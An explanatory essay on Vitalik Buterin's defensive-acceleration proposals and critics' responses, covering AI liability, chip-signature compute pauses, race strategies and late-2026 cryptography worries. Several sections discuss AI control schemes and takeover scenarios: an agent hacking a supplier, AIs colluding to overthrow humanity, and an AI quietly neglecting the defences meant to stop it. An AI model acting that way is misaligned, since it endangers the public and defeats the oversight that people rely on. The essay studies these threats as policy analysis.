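By January 2025, Buterin thought superintelligence might arrive within five years, according to Blockmedia's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction*, so he also wanted policies for slowing it down. In "d/acc: one year later", he conceded that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build dangerous systems. He proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

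Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent to manage its orders. A start-up runs the agent on a large laboratory's model, and the agent hacks a supplier's computers to speed up a delivery. Buterin would hold the haulage firm liable first, as the user. It chose how to use the AI, and the risk of a lawsuit would lead it to prefer tools that follow instructions closely over agents that pursue goals on their own. Holding users liable also gives developers less reason to spy on their customers or lock out whole countries.

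Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, though, and some are anonymous. Buterin therefore accepts making the start-up (which he calls the deployer) and the laboratory (the developer) liable. He suggests a kind of tax on control, under which those who keep control of a model must use some of it to protect the public. Developers who release a model openly and can no longer control it would have to do less. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to do catastrophic harm. In the example, the supplier could then share the blame because it left its computers insecure. That seems harsh on a small business or a hospital, but it would give almost everyone a reason to invest in cyber defence.

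Liability works best for damage that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for. A company that can lose at most $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The threat of lawsuits might make AI agents more careful, but it cannot be the main protection against extinction, the risk Buterin considers gravest.

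### A weekly signature

The soft pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. A training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years on a tenth of the hardware, and 25 years on a hundredth. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work on safety could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

His trigger is a judgment and not a fixed threshold: warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI has begun to do things that risk catastrophe. Governments could enforce a pause by registering chips and checking where they are, but Buterin also describes a cryptographic method:

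1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a permission to keep running. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies cannot keep one country's data centres running while they shut down another's.

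The scheme could also require the bodies to publish their signatures on a blockchain, and the chip to verify a zero-knowledge proof that they had done so. Nobody could then secretly authorise a favoured army's chips.

Buterin argues that a worldwide off switch would be a narrow power that applies to everyone equally, although it looks like the kind of central power d/acc is meant to avoid. The three bodies could not direct anyone's AI or read anyone's data, and laptops would keep working. He also thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware.

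This addresses the fear of favouritism better than the fear of blackmail. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop it alone, and could threaten to do so unless it got something it wanted. It could also extend the pause beyond two years, since nothing in the chips enforces an end date. If two of the three signatures were enough, no single body could do either, but stopping a dangerous AI would take two bodies instead of one. The scheme also depends on the few companies that make advanced chips, any of which could secretly build an unlocked batch for its own government. The soft pause therefore creates some central power, though much less than a single organisation would have if it owned the only superintelligence.

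Buterin calls both policies stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind of measure. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development.

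### Plan C

Buterin wanted limits to apply to everyone because he distrusted plans in which one side wins and then sets the terms. In the 2025 post he criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and then press China into a deal. Almost two years later he found a gentler version of this strategy in the work of the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been one of his heroes since he was a teenager.

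*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A, Alexander's first choice, is a global pause, ideally for decades, to give people time to work on alignment (making AI reliably pursue what humans want) or on raising human intelligence. Plan C is for a world where people fail to agree on such a pause. Suppose a company that takes alignment seriously is six months ahead of its nearest careless rival. It keeps racing until its AI is on the brink of superintelligence, then stops, spends the six months on alignment, and releases the result just before the rival catches up. If two careful companies share a two-month lead, they agree to stop together and spend those two months on alignment. The companies stop this late so that they can use the most advanced AIs for the research.

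Alexander's post argues against a view he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that careful companies must stop even if others race on, that their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that careful countries should restrict AI even if no others do. Alexander thinks this gives up the fallback for little or no gain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a global pause is 10%, and humanity survives 80% of the time with a pause and 40% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 44%, of which Plan C contributes 36 percentage points. If a wave of resignations reduced Plan C's success rate to 35%, it would have to double the chance of a pause to 20% to keep overall survival at 44%. If it reduced the rate only to 39%, raising the chance of a pause to a little over 12% would be enough.

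So a lot depends on how much damage the resignations would do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

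Plan C also requires the company to have a lead over its rivals that it can use up. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic is following much the same plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. CA23 expects the company to end with a "pivotal act", a decisive use of its AI to make the world safe. Alexander's definition of Plan C ends at the release and doesn't cover what the new AI would do about rivals only days behind. Letting them finish would bring the danger back, while stopping them would give the company that made the AI power over everyone else.

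### Why Buterin expects an arms race

Buterin published his objection, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on 28 November and stated "medium confidence in all of this". He compares Plan C with the openly nationalist view that America should simply win the AI race. He finds Alexander's version wiser and better meant, but thinks the two are basically the same in practice. The argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good side, so we should build it first.

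Buterin's argument draws on Alexander's own earlier essay "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", in which Alexander praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin adds the old moral rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because a lead in AI is useful to whoever has it, and every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one.

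EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that if several laboratories follow the plan, each will see the others' progress as a threat, and an arms race will follow. The pressure to stay ahead would also encourage laboratories to keep secrets and trust fewer people. In the six-month example, the two leading companies can stop together if they trust each other. But if each doubts the other's commitment to safety, the company in front counts only its lead over the one just behind it, which may be a few weeks, and neither dares to stop.

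*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander accepts that careful companies may fail to agree on a pause, but denies that the better side should then surrender. He opposes war, yet would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

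Pace objects that these comparisons leave out the danger of the better side winning. He imagines a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, whoever fired them. One country is secretly building enough to seize power by threatening everyone with extinction, and another races to do the same first so that it can strip the first country of its power. Pace doubts that anyone should reward the second country. His comparison fits AI better than Alexander's if careful companies are nearly as likely as careless ones to lose control of a superintelligence, but not if their care makes a large difference. The comparisons can't settle how much difference care makes, because that depends on how hard alignment is and how much a few months of research would help.

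A company can also pause alone without giving up the race. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading laboratory halt its work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. For a company six months ahead, a one-month trial would use up a sixth of the lead and show whether anyone else was willing to stop. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working. But most of Alexander's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, because he is criticising people who would stop with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

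According to EconoTimes, Buterin presents resigning and speaking out as one option for worried employees, not an obligation. He also offers less confrontational options, such as moving to work that is wholly for social benefit or leaving the field with dignity.

### Open models and divided ones

Buterin's distrust of a small winning group also explains his sympathy for open-weight laboratories, in China and elsewhere, whose models anyone can download and run. Critics call some of them "distillation attackers", accusing them of training their models on the answers of other companies' models, but Buterin has a hard time taking the insult seriously. He thinks open weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also doubts promises to share the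 wealth from AI, because the plans he has seen favour the companies' own countries and give everyone else no enforceable claim.

This is a good argument about dependence, because a hospital in Kenya that runs a downloaded model does not lose it when an American company or official changes a policy. It is weaker on the balance of power, because a company with 100,000 graphics cards can run vastly more copies of the same model than a person with one. Open release is also permanent, so a developer cannot recall a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, and a soft pause aimed at data centres would not reach copies on home computers. And when open models follow closely behind the leaders, a careful company has less time to spend on alignment before others catch up. Someone who thinks Plan C is the best remaining hope will see that as a serious drawback. It matters less to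 Buterin because he thinks the plan would probably lead to a race anyway.

Buterin wants many organisations to hold defensive AI tools, so that none has a decisive advantage, along with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He also considers what he would recommend if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more opposed to open weights. For a powerful model that stays closed, he has suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide the model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control them all.

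A simple way to do this would be to put the first third of a model's layers in one country, the next third in a second and the rest in a third. Each piece of text would pass through all three, and any country could stop the model by switching off its part. This would be slow. If each crossing took a tenth of a second, every word or part of a word would spend about 0.3 seconds in transit, and an answer of 1,000 such pieces would take five minutes. That delay might be acceptable for closely supervised scientific research, but not for defending a computer network during an attack. The three countries would also have the same veto as the three bodies that sign for the chips, and would have to keep cooperating while companies outside the arrangement ran their models at full speed.

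## How AI safety writers responded, and whether defence can keep up

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, said *My techno-optimism* had won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who were frightened of it. He thought it might be the only thing that Marc Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had both shared with approval. Buterin said it appealed to both sides because he took each side's worst fear seriously, whether that was extinction or an inescapable world government.

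His estimate of the danger also lies between the extremes. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 10%. A year later he said 8 or 9%, partly because AI had improved more slowly than many people expected, though the slowdown did not last. Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, called this almost the most inconvenient number. The benefits of AI would justify full speed if the risk were one in 10,000, but plainly not if it were one in two. At around one in ten, a programme that reduces the danger while keeping most of the benefits is very attractive. It is less attractive to anyone who thinks disaster is likely.

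In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, praised Buterin's essay for not being a "totalizing vision". He thought simple creeds, from Marxism-Leninism to e/acc, tend to work horribly in practice, and that Buterin had managed real tensions instead of denying them. *AISN #27*, a December 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, recommended the essay's "thoughtful view" of protective technologies to readers worried about catastrophe.

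The idea also attracted investors. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, set up a programme for it. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, and the incubator got an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

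### Who pays for defence

Buterin had written that maximising profit would not by itself lead to the right technologies. Nielsen objected that Buterin never said how markets should change. Safety is often a public good, which means people benefit whether or not they pay, so too few do. Suppose germ-killing lamps cost a café $1,000 a year and spare each of its 200 regular customers $20 worth of illness. The lamps are worth $4,000 a year to the customers, but the owner pays the full cost and earns perhaps a few hundred dollars in extra custom. Nielsen's own example is the covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

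Buterin's later proposals, legal liability and deep funding, address part of this problem, but neither would pay for the café's lamps. Nobody is liable for an ordinary flu, and deep funding only divides money that a donor has already given. A start-up programme has a similar gap, because it favours defences that a company can sell to one customer at a time. Governments are the obvious buyers for the rest. Buterin told Wiblin that many measures against pandemics needed no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money, but that governments were neglecting them.

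### Whether a movement can hold builders to it

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, shared the essay there the day it appeared. In his post, *My techno-optimism [By Vitalik Buterin]* (habryka, 2023), he agreed with a lot of it but had conflicting feelings about creating social movements and ideologies of this kind. Nielsen was also uneasy, observing that visions of technology need a good label to survive, that they then gather tribes, and that "tribe is often the enemy of good thought".

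The label is loosely defined, though. One LessWrong reader asked others to summarise d/acc in a paragraph without looking it up, to see whether anyone else had found a single idea in the 10,000-word essay. A loose definition is less likely to become dogma, but it also gives followers little reason to turn down a well-paid project that fails the test.

In a sympathetic reply on LessWrong in March 2025, one writer developed this last point. The writer argued that d/acc works only if its followers build only technology that qualifies as d/acc, give social approval to others who do the same, and pass the habit on to people who will outlive them. Religions, markets and democracy have spread across centuries, but few ideas do, and people may drop the d/acc culture if their incentives run against it. The writer would rather leave future generations incentives than values. The writer also doubted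 that small groups can keep up, since a large group can build everything a small one can and more. Solar panels, for example, can power a single household, but making them takes a large industry.

Buterin's 2025 policies are a fair response to the concern about incentives, because a lawsuit or a limit on computing power affects even companies that have never heard of d/acc. But those laws need voters and officials who want them, so he still needs d/acc's culture. He has no comparable answer to the concern about large groups. Much of what he recommends, including Starlink, depends on a big manufacturer even when the user is a village.

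### Threats that allow no second try

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, responded within days. He was delighted with the essay's tone and called it the type of discussion he would like to be having. His main point was that Buterin had stated the problem excellently but proposed solutions that would not work for AI, so readers might come away thinking the problem had been dealt with. He thought the proposal to merge with AIs was confused and unlikely to lead to anything stable.

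Buterin had already conceded that his four kinds of defence would not stop a superintelligence. Nielsen offers some comfort about stability, using the example of chess. Programs have been far better than people at chess for years, yet people still control the game, and there is no sign of programs taking over the world championship. But the championship's organisers can keep machines out, whereas an army that did so would lose to one that used them.

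Other readers questioned the historical examples. People lived with London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer for years before fixing them, and one commenter asked what happens if a technology's first serious failure kills everyone. Nielsen added a more general version of this worry to his notes a day after publishing them. Humanity usually survives dangerous inventions because a worse threat provokes a stronger response, but he fears there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. If people could build a nuclear bomb from kitchen equipment, for example, no law or treaty would help much once the method was public. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thinks it is a good start that leaves out the central problem of how to avoid learning them.

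Buterin took up this problem in a July 2025 essay, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reposted and annotated as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). People who believe in such recipes often conclude that only a dominant power with universal surveillance can prevent disaster. Buterin replied that no such power exists today, and that if one did, a hostile AI could take over its surveillance and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Kokotajlo shares this preference but thinks hunting the wolves is sometimes the only option. He gives the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour that always works. There might be no reliable armour against a recipe for ruin either.

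### Defence in the AI 2027 scenario

Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an American company, OpenBrain, races against China and wrongly believes its AI is aligned. A successor system, Consensus-1, gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

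Most critics of AI 2027 disputed its dates. Buterin expects a slower timeline, but he focused on the ending, objecting that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He pointed out that the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should be able to install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings.

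Buterin gives rough numbers for the biological attack. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, sensors that immediately tell people they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these make a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out, but with a 10-fold cut each case would still lead to 1.5 more and the outbreak would keep growing. Without the sensors, the factor is only 6 and each case leads to 2.5 more. A silent weapon would be designed to avoid detection, so Buterin wants devices that can recognise genetic sequences nobody has seen before.

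He claims only that an AI already in a strong position might not attack if the attack could easily go wrong. Even this depends on three conditions. Some of the forces that protect people must be outside Consensus-1's control, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of them at once, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the story, that more time would help defenders, and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he saw no contradiction in the scenario, in which the leading companies have bought, partnered with or crushed their rivals by 2028. The AIs that cure cancer are therefore the same ones that plan the takeover, and they would have no reason to build a device that protected people from them. He also distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. France might make its power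 grid impossible to hack and still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

The researcher Abram Demski argued more generally that AIs could fail to invent the technology that would stop them, or invent a poor version, because in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition and defensive technology comes from AIs. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs on similar data by similar methods, and the AIs could end up with similar faults.

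Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought people might catch this. OpenBrain's staff could ask both the AI and human experts for their 50 most promising defences. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list reforms to stop its leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and he thinks the company would be carrying out few or none of the best ones. People don't treat this as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about which reforms are obvious. An AI could likewise fund many defensive projects and neglect only the most important ones.

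That comparison is persuasive if the staff already trust their AI, as the scenario assumes, but weaker if they are suspicious from the start. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a company united in demanding such defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI, and Kokotajlo conceded this.

The disagreement is mostly about who controls the second-best AI. Davidson thinks a friendly AI six months behind the leader could still protect people, because even a superintelligence needs years to build factories and armies. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too long. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. If every leading AI is hostile, they may agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them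 might betray the others for a reward from humans. Critics of that idea doubted that people could hold a superintelligence to a bargain.

Buterin's argument depends on there being at least one capable AI that is trustworthy and independent of the leading AI developer. He has given good reasons for wanting such an AI and for thinking it would be useful, but he has not shown how it would come to exist if the leading developers move as fast as *AI 2027* supposes. Kokotajlo invited him to write his own version of the scenario up to 2035, and predicted that he would get stuck at the point where someone has to build the defensive tools in time.

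The same gap appears in Buterin's plan for resisting persuasion. He imagines a superintelligent persuader facing a person who has a slightly weaker AI as an adviser. A commenter on the 2023 essay had warned that the two jobs are unequal, because an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from honest argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had not read Buterin's essay but challenged everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out again. His example is a single failure that did not involve superintelligence, but it suggests that a defence can be possible and still arrive late.

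### Software and cryptography in 2026

Buterin was most confident about software, where he expects the "endgame" to favour defenders, although many security experts think attackers will always find another flaw. He reasons that a developer with an excellent AI bug-finder can run it before releasing a program, so an attacker who runs the same tool afterwards will find nothing. The evidence he gave in 2025, a falling number of bugs per thousand lines of code in a survey compiled for him by an AI research tool, is a thin basis for a forecast. His better argument starts from the scenario's own assumption of a hundred million superintelligent AIs. If they cannot write safe code for the systems that keep people alive, they are much weaker than described.

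In September 2026 he still expected AI to help defenders through formal verification. An attacker needs only one flaw, and a developer who hunts for flaws never knows how many remain. A proof that a program meets its specification rules out every violation of that specification. Writing such proofs used to take far more labour than writing the program, but AI can now do much of that work.

A proof about a program still relies on assumptions about its cryptography. In elliptic-curve systems, a private key is a large number k, and the public key is the point kG, the result of adding a fixed point G to itself k times. Computers can calculate kG quickly from k, but the system is secure only if nobody can work backwards from kG to k. A verified wallet will release money only for a valid signature, but someone who learned to recover k could produce that signature and empty the wallet without the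 program violating its proof.

By 3 December 2026 this had become a practical concern. Anthropic and OpenAI had undisclosed cryptographic findings, and both had joined the call for post-quantum cryptography that Mowshowitz reported. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, writes that outside experts mostly guessed the findings involved an attack on elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

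On 6 December Buterin said an attack on BLS12-381 was "maybe within nation-state reach". BLS12-381 is the elliptic curve used for the signatures of Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve new entries to its blockchain. He was relying on rumours, not a published attack. He said that people in informal networks had been right about earlier revelations, and that nobody with direct knowledge was willing to say anything useful in public.

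Experts disagreed about how much to believe. The cryptographer Ian Miers had heard the same thing, but third-hand. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, criticised the Ethereum Foundation's warning of the same day about BN254, the curve that Tornado Cash uses, because it did not specify an attack, cost or level of security. Buterin had put BN254 at about 78 bits, meaning the best attack takes around 2⁷⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need three and a half days, compared with about ten trillion years at 128 bits, a common target. Guillemet traced the 78-bit figure to a public challenge site that had not accepted any of the submitted attacks and whose scores did not account for the enormous memory they would require. He still considered it legitimate to warn users. More than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million, left Tornado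 Cash's two largest pools within three hours.

No public evidence shows that anyone has broken Ethereum, or that the foundation's warning was connected to the AI companies' findings. But the episode exposes a limit to Buterin's forecast about software, which was based on bugs that a developer can find and fix before release. Even a verified program is vulnerable if the mathematics it shares with other programs has a weakness, and fixing that means replacing the mathematics everywhere.

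Defenders can switch to hash-based signatures, which do not use elliptic curves and so would not be affected by an attack on them. Ethereum's developers had spent five weeks reworking their plans to adopt hash-based cryptography as soon as practical, and Torpey reports that the foundation was moving resources to it even where this set back other projects. But switching takes time, because a blockchain has to persuade thousands of independent operators and users, whereas a company such as Apple can send an update to its own devices. Someone who already had a working attack could use it without anyone's agreement. Nine prominent Bitcoin developers had promised only to draft proposals by the end of January 2027.

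Buterin had also assumed that the best tools for finding flaws would be openly available. In December the people who knew most worked at closed companies, and Buterin was piecing together rumours. D/acc is supposed to end this dependence on a few organisations. But the secrecy may also have protected his users, because if an open-weight model had made the same discovery first, thieves could have learned the method on the same day as the people trying to replace the curves.
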